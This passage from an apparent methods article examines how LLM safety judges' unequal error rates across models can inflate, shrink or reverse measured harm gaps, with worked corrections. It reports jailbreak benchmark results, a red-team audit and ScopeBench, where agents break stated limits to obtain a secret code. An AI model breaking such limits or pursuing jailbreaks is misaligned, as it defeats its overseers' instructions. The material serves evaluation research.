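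PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the harm rate in the human-labelled sample and adds λ × (the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled responses − its flag rate on the labelled ones), with λ chosen to minimise the variance. As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the human-labelled harm rate instead of becoming unstable. Chen and colleagues show that, with binary labels and the best λ, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible in large samples. However, it needs human labels on responses from the model under evaluation. *Bias and Uncertainty* proves that PPI++ can use another model's labels without bias only if λ equals 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference can also be biased if the labelled sample has a different harm rate from the responses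 under test, for example because an evaluator deliberately chose difficult cases. Labelling a random sample of each model's own responses avoids both problems.

The next table compares these methods on the baseline judge, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on both models, and on the judge from the reversed example. For each judge, the evaluator has 10,000 judge labels per model and a separate random sample of 500 human-labelled responses per model. The calculations treat all samples as independent. Each cell gives the expected gap in points, with its standard error in brackets.

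| Method | Equal errors | Reversed example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | 3.4 (0.48) | −1.2 (0.35) |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | 4.0 (0.59) | −1.8 (0.55) |
| Model-specific Rogan–Gladen | 4.0 (1.79) | 4.0 (1.70) |
| PPI++ | 4.0 (1.30) | 4.0 (1.18) |
| Human labels alone | 4.0 (1.89) | 4.0 (1.89) |

With equal errors, the shared correction is right on average and three times as precise as the model-specific one, which explains its appeal. In the reversed example, its precision is about the same, and an evaluator would typically report a 95% interval from −2.9 to −0.7 points, with no sign in the interval that the order was wrong.

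Model-specific Rogan–Gladen correction is only slightly more precise than ignoring the judge and using the 500 human labels per model. Lee and colleagues derive when correcting a judge beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and judge labels are unlimited, their condition reduces to

J² ≥ 1 / [1 + 4π(1 − π)].

Correcting for a judge's sensitivity and specificity beats using human labels alone only if both are at least 93% at a harm rate of 10%, or at least 99% at a harm rate of 1%. In Lee and colleagues' tests on human preference data from Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges was accurate enough for this. PPI++ has no such threshold in large samples, because it can give an inaccurate judge little or no weight.

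### Sharing labels by type of response

A compromise is possible if the judge's errors depend on a feature that the evaluator can record, such as response length. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping responses by that feature, estimating error rates and correcting within each group, and then combining the results. Models can share human labels within a group as long as the judge has the same error rates on each model's responses in that group.

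The earlier judge that caught 60% of harmful responses about fraud and 90% of those about violence meets this condition. Ignoring false alarms, it flagged 54 fraud and 27 violence responses from A, and 12 fraud and 54 violence responses from B.

| Per 1,000 responses | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 81 | 66 | 1.5 |
| Shared correction (÷ 0.735) | 110 | 90 | 2.0 |
| Fraud ÷ 0.6 plus violence ÷ 0.9 | 90 + 30 = 120 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 4.0 |

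Correcting by topic recovers the true gap without any model-specific error rates. It would not correct the error caused by A's habit of opening with a warning unless the evaluator knew to group responses by that habit. The evaluator also needs enough human-labelled harmful responses in each group to estimate the judge's sensitivity there, which is difficult when harm is rare.

### Grading against a reference system

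The jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues divides each system's observed unsafe-response rate by that of a fixed reference system instead of correcting the rate. The reference is the second-best of the smaller models on prompts without an attack. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair" and anything higher earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less.

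Maple and colleagues knew that their evaluator misses 16.4% of violating responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, and they advise readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise. They chose to compare each system with a common reference, reasoning that this should cancel part of the error all systems share, since the same evaluator assesses them all.

This reasoning is sound for missed harm, because equal sensitivity leaves the ratio of a system's harm rate to the reference's unchanged when there are no false alarms. Shared false alarms, however, pull that ratio towards 1. Suppose the published error rates applied to every system and the reference had a true harm rate of 8%. Its observed rate would be 41.6%. A system would need an observed rate below 20.8% to be rated "Very Good", but even a perfectly harmless one would score 37.9%. Systems would be rated "Good" at any true harm rate below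 about 53%, where "Fair" begins.

The calculation above cannot exactly describe what happened in the benchmark. If J is positive, an observed rate cannot be lower than the false-positive rate, which was published as 37.9%. Yet the average observed rate was 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one. With the published error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula converts these to impossible harm rates of −42% and −59%. The evaluator's false-positive rate must therefore have been lower in the benchmark. One likely reason is a different mix of responses. The team chose its evaluator using 859 human-labelled responses from 15 original prompts, while the benchmark used 264 prompts. The grades are probably less compressed than in the calculation above, but the published error rates are not enough to work out by how much.

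Dividing both systems' rates by the same reference cannot change their order, just as dividing both by J cannot. Suppose system A has a true harm rate of 12.5% and system B has one of 7.5%. The evaluator catches 83.6% of harmful responses from both, but it also flags 37.9% of A's harmless responses and 40.4% of B's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 0.836 × 12.5% = 10.45% | 0.836 × 7.5% = 6.27% |
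| False alarms | 0.379 × 87.5% = 33.16% | 0.404 × 92.5% = 37.37% |
| Observed rate | 43.6% | 43.6% |

A false-positive difference of 2.5 points erases a true gap of 5 points, and a slightly larger difference would reverse it. Because their observed rates would be equal, the two systems would receive the same grade against any reference. If B were the reference, A would be graded "Fair" on the true ratio of 1.67 but "Good" on the observed ratio of 1.

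Judge errors on the reference model also affect every grade at once. Suppose a system's observed rate is 16% and the reference's is 10%. The ratio is 1.6, so the system is graded "Fair". If extra false alarms raised the reference's rate to 11%, the ratio would fall to 1.45 and the grade would change to "Good", even though the system's responses were the same.

Maple and colleagues say that relative grading does not remove error that varies with response length and format. They report the evaluator's two error rates for all systems pooled, not for each system. Their human-labelled set of 859 responses from 12 systems, or about 72 each, would support only rough estimates per system. Even if all 72 were harmless, the standard error of the difference between two systems' false-positive rates would be about 8 points. For a difference of 2.5 points to be two standard errors from zero, each system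 would need roughly 3,050 harmless responses. Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of human labels from a wider range of systems for the next version.

### One pair of error rates for eight agents

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applies one pair of judge error rates to all eight AI models it compares. Each model gets 30 security-testing tasks in which it can find a secret code only by breaking a stated limit, such as an instruction not to change who owns a support ticket, so submitting the code proves a violation. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checks the other runs for violations.

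An expert then labelled 100 of those other runs without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The judge had flagged 50 of them for a violation and had not flagged the other 50. The expert confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged runs and found none in the rest of the sample. After weighting for how often the judge flagged runs overall, Caldwell and colleagues estimated the judge's sensitivity at 100% and its false-positive rate at 9.5%.

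The correction applies the Rogan–Gladen estimator only to the runs that the judge assessed. With a sensitivity of 100%, this amounts to dividing each model's adherence rate, the share of runs without a violation, by 0.905. Gaps between models therefore grow by about a tenth, except those involving Trinity Large Thinking. Claude Opus 4.8 rises from 70.0% to 77.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 34.4% to 38.1%, which widens the gap between them from 35.6 to 39.3 points. For Trinity, the judge flagged 9.3% of the runs it assessed, less than the assumed false-positive rate of 9.5%. The corrected rate of judged violations would be negative, so it is set to zero.

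Caldwell and colleagues present these corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis. Their main results are the violations proved by a submitted code and the uncorrected total. They acknowledge that the judge's errors may vary with the model under test, but an audit of 100 runs gives only about 12 per model, far too few to measure that variation.

They also had reason not to reuse error rates from elsewhere. The same judge had a false-positive rate of 34.6% on an earlier set of 100 human-labelled runs, and using that figure would have set the judged violations of six of the eight models to zero.

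The submitted codes help settle the largest comparisons. Sonnet 4.6 submitted the code in 32.2% of its runs, so its adherence could be at most 67.8% even if all the judge's flags on it were false alarms. Opus 4.8's adherence is at least 70.0% if the judge missed none of its violations. So unequal false alarms cannot explain why Opus 4.8 ranks above Sonnet 4.6 in the runs Caldwell and colleagues collected.

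Differences in judge error between models can reverse their order when their scores are closer. GLM-5.2 has an uncorrected adherence of 65.0% and GPT-5.4 mini has 60.6%. If the judge's false-positive rate were 6% on GLM-5.2 and 13% on GPT-5.4 mini, correcting each score with that model's own rate would give 69.1% and 69.7%, putting GPT-5.4 mini ahead.

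## Has a sign reversal been measured with real models?

Yes, although the clearest case concerns correct answers, not harmful ones. In the 2026 preprint *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, marked 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen 2.5's as correct. This changed Gemma 3's margin over Qwen 2.5 from +4.8 points to −12.7 points (95% interval −17.3 to −7.9).

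As in the earlier examples from this study, a positive label means a correct answer. Sensitivity is therefore the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Gemma 3 is model A because its true accuracy is higher in all four subjects that Fiedler tested. The error rates are weak evidence about safety judges, which do a different task.

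### How the study worked

Both models answered each question with step-by-step reasoning. Fiedler collected five outputs per question, kept the first one in the required format and deleted the letter of the final answer. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B then each judged the same responses. Each judge read the question and the remaining text, worked through the problem on its own and answered yes if the model's reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

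Fiedler randomly assigned a third of each subject's questions to a calibration set and used the answer key to estimate the judges' error rates there. The other two thirds formed the test set, which was used to calculate the true and raw gaps. Biology's 717 questions were split into about 239 for calibration and 478 for testing. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which here meant randomly resampling each set 10,000 times with replacement.

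The answer key covers every test question, so the true gap on those questions is known exactly. A safety evaluator who has people label a sample of responses can only estimate the true gap, which makes a reversal harder to demonstrate.

### Why the biology ranking reversed

Both judges accepted nearly all of Qwen 2.5's correct answers and rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's.

| Judge | Sensitivity (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5) | False-positive rate (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5) | J (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5) |
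|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 74.6%, 98.8% | 65.2%, 60.5% | 0.09, 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.6%, 97.5% | 56.5%, 44.7% | 0.18, 0.53 |

For Mistral Large, J̄ is 0.24 and the average true accuracy is 74.2%. The decomposition gives

D* = 0.24 × 4.8 + 0.742 × (−24.2) + 0.258 × 4.7,

which is about 1.1 − 18.0 + 1.2, or −15.6 points before rounding the terms. Almost the whole reversal comes from the sensitivity difference, which has a large weight because about three quarters of the answers were correct. Shrinkage had already reduced the true lead to about one point, so there was little left to offset it.

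The predicted gap of −15.6 points differs from the measured −12.7 because the error rates and the raw gap come from different questions. At the calibration error rates, Mistral Large would have accepted 72.4% of Gemma 3's test answers and 88.0% of Qwen 2.5's, but it accepted 69.9% and 82.6%. It also judged the test answers five times and the calibration answers once. The difference of about 3 points is roughly one standard error of the predicted gap, so sampling error alone could explain it.

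With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the decomposition predicts a gap of −12.2 points, and the measured gap was −11.5, with an interval from −16.5 to −6.3. This judge put Gemma 3 far behind, although the two belong to the same model family and a same-family bias would be expected to help Gemma 3.

### What the corrections did

Fiedler tried the shared correction, which applied Qwen 2.5's error rates to both models, as well as the model-specific correction and two versions of PPI++. One version of PPI++ used half of the calibration questions, which gave it the same total number of labels as the shared correction. The other used all of them.

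| Method, biology | Mistral Large: gap in points (95% interval) | Gemma 4 31B: gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Model-specific Rogan–Gladen | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, half the questions | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
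| PPI++, all the questions | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |
| Answer key | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The shared correction necessarily kept the wrong sign, and it made the error much larger. For Mistral Large, it divided the raw gap by Qwen 2.5's J of 0.38, which multiplied the gap by about 2.6. It estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, less than a third of the true figure, and its interval for the gap was entirely below −19 points.

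Model-specific correction removed the false confidence but gave no useful ranking. Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3 was close to zero, so dividing by it magnified small uncertainties in the judge's error rates until the interval for Gemma 3's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

Only PPI++ recovered the correct order, but it made Gemma 3's lead about three times too large. Three of its four intervals lay wholly above the true lead of 4.8 points. The main reason seems to be which questions were in the calibration set. The judges were so uninformative about Gemma 3 that its PPI++ estimate was close to its accuracy on the calibration questions. The published estimates for either judge imply that Gemma 3 led by about 11 or 12 points on those questions. Chen and colleagues prove that basic prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from the observed rate,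 is unbiased at any sample size. Such overestimates should therefore roughly average out over many random splits, but an evaluator usually has only one split.

Mistral Large's labels were almost no use for estimating Gemma 3's accuracy. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that even unlimited judge labels can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the truth. Here ρ² was about 0.008, so the judge could add less than 1%. They also prove that the factor cannot exceed two when the judge agrees with the truth less often than the evaluated model is right. That limit applied here too, because Mistral Large agreed with the answer key on about 65% of Gemma 3's answers and Gemma 3 was right on 77%.

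### False gaps, inflation and lucky results

The same models and judges produced different outcomes in the other three subjects. The next table shows Gemma 3's rate minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw gap (95% interval) | Sensitivity difference | False-positive difference | 100 × difference in J |
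|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −24.2* | 4.7 | −28.9* |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −22.9* | 11.8 | −34.7* |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −6.0* | 6.0 | −11.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −4.1 | −1.1 | −3.0 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 2.6 | 2.5 (−1.4 to 6.4) | 2.0 | 6.2 | −4.2 |
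| Law, Gemma 4 31B | 2.6 | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.5) | −8.2 | 1.2 | −9.4 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 1.2 | 9.3 (5.6 to 12.8) | 5.5 | 15.9* | −10.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | 1.2 | 1.2 (−1.9 to 4.3) | −3.8 | 2.5 | −6.2 |

Five of the eight raw gaps have the wrong sign. The two in maths are better described as false gaps, because a true lead of 0.3 points is only two or three questions out of about 860. The one in law is not statistically significant. The two in biology are clear reversals, but they come from the same responses, so they are closer to one finding checked with two judges than to two independent findings.

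In maths, the shared correction enlarged the false gaps to −8.9 and −5.7 points, and both intervals still excluded zero. The difference between Mistral Large's error rates on the two models explains most of this. Fiedler calculates that using Qwen 2.5's rates should lower Gemma 3's estimated accuracy by 5.4 points. The actual error was 7.3 points, and Fiedler attributes the rest to noise in the calibration set. PPI++ gave gaps between −0.9 and −0.4 points, with intervals that included the true value.

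In engineering, the shared correction raised Mistral Large's already inflated gap from 9.3 to 20.8 points. PPI++ brought it down to between 4 and 5 points, with wide intervals that included both zero and the true gap.

The most accurate-looking result in law came from a very inaccurate judge. Mistral Large put the two models' accuracies at 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. The errors of about 39 points nearly cancelled, leaving a raw gap of 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. But J̄ was only about 0.16, and a judge with that J̄ and equal error rates on both models would have reported a gap of about 0.4 points. Roughly 2 of the 2.5 points therefore came from unequal error. Applying the shared correction would have increased the gap to 12.6 points.

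### How well did the difference in J work as a warning?

Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate J on each model before using the same error rates for all of them. Fiedler treats a low J, a large difference in J between models, or a difference whose interval excludes zero as a warning sign, but does not treat the absence of these signs as proof that a comparison is valid. The results in the table support this caution.

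The interval for the difference in J excluded zero only in biology, but six of the eight raw intervals missed the true gap. The intervals from the shared correction missed it in the same six comparisons. Testing whether the difference in J was significant would have caught two of these six failures. Fiedler attributes the correct results in the other two comparisons to luck.

Low J values can help identify unreliable judges. In law, for example, Mistral Large's J was 0.14 on Gemma 3 and 0.18 on Qwen 2.5, which is reason enough to distrust it as a judge. But checking J would not have helped much in maths, where Gemma 4 31B had the highest pair of J values in the study, about 0.64 and 0.67, and still produced a significant false gap.

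The difference in J can also look harmless when a judge accepts more of one model's answers, both correct and wrong, as in the earlier examples with equal J. Engineering with Mistral Large is a real case. Sensitivity differs by 5.5 points and the false-positive rate by 15.9, so the difference in J is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. By a rough calculation, S is about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

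J was lower on Gemma 3 in all eight comparisons, but the raw gap was too low in five, about right in two and too high in one. The sign of the difference in J therefore does not indicate which model the judge favours.

Testing the error rates separately would have worked better. At least one error rate differed significantly between the two models in four of the six failed comparisons and in neither of the two lucky ones. The separate tests still missed the failures in maths and law with Gemma 4 31B, where the intervals for the sensitivity difference only just included zero. Eight comparisons of the same two models are too few to establish how often any of these checks would work elsewhere, but they show that a calibration set of several hundred questions can be too small to reveal a harmful difference.

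### Was it judge error or a different target?

The answer key records whether the final letter was correct, while the judges decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. If a model chooses the right letter after a faulty argument, a judge that rejects the argument has followed its instructions, but the study counts the rejection as a missed correct answer.

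This mismatch can depend on the model. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) used three language models to score the reasoning steps of three small models. Among correct answers, the share with flawed reasoning was 50.2% for Mistral 7B and 69.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over three benchmarks. A judge that graded reasoning perfectly by that standard would accept about 50% of Mistral 7B's correct answers and 31% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Measured against an answer key, its sensitivity would appear to differ by 19 points between the two models, even though it made no mistakes.

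Advani's result does not explain the biology reversal, though. Based on that result, we would expect judges to often reject Qwen 2.5's correct answers, but Fiedler's judges accepted nearly all of them. Advani also used different benchmarks, did not test Gemma 3 and used language models to identify the flaws, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Two judges had the same estimated sensitivity of 74.6% on Gemma 3's biology answers, which suggests that something about those answers led the judges to reject correct ones. Perhaps Gemma 3 sometimes explained too little for its reasoning to imply a particular letter. Deleting the final letter could also have affected the models unequally, because Fiedler's procedure did not remove answers stated earlier in a response. If Qwen 2.5 repeated itself more often, the judges would have seen its answers more often. Someone could check both explanations by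 reading the roughly 50 correct Gemma 3 answers that each judge rejected in the biology calibration set.

The judges' labels ranked the two models' accuracy in the wrong order, so an evaluator who used them to measure accuracy would have published a false result. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the judges misreading responses and how much from the question Fiedler asked them. Hiding the final answer may also have made the judges less accurate than usual. The study is good evidence that a statistically significant reversal can happen, but it is a single-author preprint about two small models, so it is weak evidence of how often reversals occur.

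### Other rankings that changed

Dorner and colleagues reported an earlier case in a peer-reviewed paper. They used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU, an older exam benchmark, as the answer key to rank the ten models that scored highest on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Llama 3 70B's answers were 79% accurate, but the resulting ranking differed strongly from the true one. Part of the difference came from the method itself, because Llama 3 70B was one of the ten models and its answers necessarily matched the key.

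They also prove that a judge of this kind can completely reverse the ranking of models that are better than the judge. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly. Model X gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 10 more. X disagrees with the judge only on its 5 extra correct answers, so it scores 95. Y disagrees on 10 and scores 90. The judge therefore ranks X above Y, although X's true accuracy is 85% and Y's is 90%. The proof assumes two-option questions and models that are right whenever the judge is, so real rankings need not reverse completely.

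For safety, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by harm rate under 12 versions of the judge's prompt. The average Kendall's τ between rankings was 0.89, so on average slightly less than one of the 15 model pairs changed order between two prompts. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, and most changes were among the four in the middle. Since every prompt was applied to the same responses, two prompts that order a pair differently cannot both be right unless they define harm differently. The comparison doesn't show which prompt is wrong, so it is indirect evidence of a reversal.

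Crayton tested whether judge error distorts differences between prompts, rather than between models, and found inflation but no reversal. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and then received different follow-up prompts. On 300 matched cases, an automatic scorer found that expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. Under the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the increase by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under the scorer and the reference labels. As in Crayton's other audit, the reference labels came from a language model, so these figures do not measure error against human judgement.

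## How much does safety-judge error differ between models?

The best available estimates for safety judges show small differences in error between models, with wide margins of error. The clear reversal on biology questions concerned correct answers. Most safety studies do not report a judge's error rates for each model. Maple and colleagues, for example, published only pooled rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking studies rarely assess their judges model by model.

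### One judge's error rates on four models

The most detailed exception is *AI Security Leaderboard*, in which the research organisation FAR.AI tested how well leading models resist attempts to obtain help with weapons and cyberattacks. Its judge flags a response only if three scores from GPT-5.4-mini are all high enough. Five members of FAR.AI's red team, who test models by attacking them, labelled 600 responses, counting a response as harmful if it gave specific, usable help with the attacker's request. A second person independently labelled 20% of the sample, and agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.80 (Cohen's kappa).

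The table gives the final error rates, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Harmless responses | False-positive rate | Harmful responses | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0.0% (0.0–3.7) | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 2.0% (0.6–7.0) | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | 4.6% (1.8–11.2) | 85 | 24.7% (16.8–34.8) |
| Grok 4.3 | 67 | 3.0% (0.8–10.2) | 161 | 23.0% (17.2–30.1) |

FAR.AI concludes from its error rates that judge error does not affect relative comparisons between models. Only Gemini and Grok have both error rates, so they are the only pair for which the decomposition can test this claim. Let Grok be model A, without assuming that it is the more harmful one. Sensitivity is 77.0% on Grok and 75.3% on Gemini, a difference of 1.7 points. The false-positive difference is −1.6 points. At an average harm rate of 10%, the error-difference term is

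S = 0.10 × 1.7 + 0.90 × (−1.6) = −1.3 points,

and at an average of 50% it is almost exactly zero. These estimates support FAR.AI's claim, but they are imprecise. The 95% interval for S runs from about −7 to +4 points at a harm rate of 10%, and from about −6 to +6 at 50%. The audit is therefore compatible with equal error and also with a judge that creates a gap of several points between equally harmful models.

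Some of the apparent equality came from the way FAR.AI checked its labels. Reviewers who could not see the judge's verdict relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed, and they agreed with the judge on 18. Nobody reviewed the other 516, so the review could only reduce the number of errors attributed to the judge. Before the review, the judge appeared to miss 31.5% of Gemini's harmful responses and 24.5% of Grok's. The review reduced this 7-point difference in sensitivity to 1.7 points. The judge had also missed all five GPT-5.5 responses that the first labellers marked as harmful. The reviewers overturned those five labels, which left no harmful responses on which to measure the judge's sensitivity for that model.

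### A sample balanced on the judge's own verdicts

The sensitivities of 77.0% and 75.3% describe the audit sample and may be much too high for the full set of attempts. For Gemini and Grok, FAR.AI chose roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and left unflagged. If most attempts failed, as seems likely, unflagged responses are underrepresented in the sample, and so are the harmful responses that the judge missed.

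The published counts show how often people found harm in each group.

| | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful among flagged responses | 124 of 126 (98%) | 64 of 68 (94%) |
| Harmful among unflagged responses | 37 of 102 (36%) | 21 of 104 (20%) |

Suppose the judge flagged 20% of all Grok's responses and 10% of all Gemini's, and that the labelled responses were typical of their groups. Of every 1,000 Grok responses, about 197 would be harmful and flagged, and 290 harmful and unflagged. The judge's sensitivity would be 197/487, or 40%, for Grok and, by the same calculation, 34% for Gemini. The true harm rates would be 49% and 28%, a gap of 21 points, but the gap between the judge's flag rates would be 10 points.

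In this example, the judge ranks the models correctly but halves the gap between them. The flag rates are invented, and different rates would give different sensitivities. Caldwell and colleagues weighted their ScopeBench audit by how often the judge flagged runs overall, and the same adjustment would make FAR.AI's error rates easier to apply to its results.

### Which of the leaderboard's differences are safe?

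The human labels are enough to establish the largest difference between the audited models, which is between Gemini and both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For Gemini, 94% of the labeled responses that the judge had flagged were harmful, as were 20% of those it had not. Gemini's true harm rate is therefore at least 20%, whatever share of its responses the judge flagged, or at least about 14% after allowing for sampling error in the unflagged group. In random samples of 100 responses each from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, none were harmful according to the final labels, so their true rates are probably below 4%. If the attempts were comparable across models, judge error cannot explain a difference that large.

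In its headline comparison of newer models, FAR.AI reports no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5, all from the same random search. A universal jailbreak is an attack that succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one subject area. Of these four models, the audit included only Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results for earlier Claude and GPT models make the zeros believable, but nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity on any model from either family.

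The comparison between Grok and Gemini is less reliable because the 75% threshold magnifies small differences in the judge's sensitivity. In the final stage of testing, the judge had to flag at least 54 of 72 responses for an attack to count. If an attack truly works on every request, the expected share of flagged responses equals the judge's sensitivity, which was close to 75% on both audited models. The next table gives the chance that such an attack counts, assuming the judge's misses are independent.

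| Sensitivity | Chance of being counted |
|---|---|
| 66.7% (biology, both models pooled) | 8% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 59% |
| 77.0% (Grok 4.3) | 71% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 88.6% (cyberattacks, both models pooled) | Over 99% |

If the judge's sensitivity were 80% on one model and 70% on another, it would count about four times as many universal jailbreaks on the first, even if the same attacks always worked on both. The audit's margin of error allows a difference in sensitivity of that size between Grok 4.3 and Gemini. The reported ratio between Grok 4.5 and Gemini is 63 to 18, or about 3.5. Judge error could therefore account for much of that ratio, although the audit gives no evidence that it did.

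Sensitivity probably also varies between attacks. Expert-guided attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini, so the judge must be recognising the results of many attacks more reliably than these averages suggest. The biology results need more caution, because the judge missed 20 of 60 harmful biology responses. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four headline models. Experts found ten on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The difference could be a real improvement, but a modest fall in the judge's sensitivity could also push attacks below the threshold.

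### Accuracy that varies with the model

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports larger differences, but in accuracy rather than sensitivity and false-positive rates. It compares four judges with human labels on responses from Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B, all open models, to requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. On responses to unmodified requests, the accuracy of one judge, also called HarmBench, ranged from 45% for Llama to 58% for Gemma-27B.

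The accuracy figures come from a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. On a balanced sample, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the HarmBench judge's J was about −0.10 on Llama and 0.16 on Gemma-27B. Taken literally, these values mean that the judge flagged Llama's harmless responses more often than its harmful ones.

The 13-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 20 combinations of model and attack had about the same number of responses, each accuracy figure came from roughly 137, and the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors. The paper also picked out this comparison from many as a striking one. With the same sample size, an accuracy of 45% would be only about 1.2 standard errors from the 50% expected from guessing.

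Even the judge's exact accuracy on each model would not show which model it favours. The next table gives two sets of error rates that are both consistent with the same pair of accuracies. It assumes that half of each model's responses are harmful, so the true safety gap is zero.

| Llama: sensitivity, false-positive rate | Gemma-27B: sensitivity, false-positive rate | Observed rates (Llama, Gemma-27B) |
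|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30% | 70%, 54% | 25%, 62% |
| 75%, 85% | 30%, 14% | 80%, 22% |

Gemma-27B looks far more harmful in the first row and far less harmful in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point with a better judge. Their example judge is 80% accurate on two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, but the expected observed rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second.

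### Labels only for responses that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also selected its responses in a way that makes its error rates hard to use elsewhere. A judge called StrongREJECT screened all the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged. This saved labelling thousands of obvious refusals, but it left out the easiest harmless responses and all the harmful ones that StrongREJECT missed.

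Suppose two models each give 1,000 harmless responses, and StrongREJECT wrongly flags 50 from model A and 150 from model B. Suppose also that a second judge wrongly flags half of the responses StrongREJECT got wrong and 1% of the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on the screened responses | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate on all harmless responses | 3.5% | 8.4% |

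Error looks equal in the screened sample, but the second judge's false-positive rate is almost 5 points higher on B. With different numbers, the screened sample could show a large difference when there is almost none overall. The sensitivity estimates have a similar problem if the two judges tend to miss the same kinds of harm. The finding that judges perform close to chance therefore applies to a difficult selection of responses, and does not mean that they would do as badly on a complete set that included plain refusals.

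The paper's sample counts are also inconsistent. It gives the total as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is probably right, because the authors labelled 2,370 responses and hired labellers did 4,272. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which reverses the percentages. It reports that the number of responses falls as the harmfulness score rises, so probably 22% were harmful. If so, more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms. In FAR.AI's audit of Gemini and Grok, people confirmed 97% of the flags, so one judge's error rate is a poor guide to another's.

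### A check that needs no human labels

Running a judge with two differently worded prompts can reveal model-dependent error without labeled responses. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate f_w and Youden's index J_w under wording w are the same for every model. As in the baseline case, the observed gap is then J_w times the true gap. The true gap does not depend on the wording, so if J_w is positive under both wordings, the models' order cannot change. If it does change, the error is model-dependent, J_w is not positive under at least one wording, or the wordings do not measure the same kind of harm.

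The data for this check come from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. It used 12 wordings of the judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Six wordings asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and six for a single overall judgement. Half of each group described the judge as an experienced safety specialist. DeepSeek V3's observed harm rate varied from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the wording. The table shows four of the 12 wordings.

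| Wording | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
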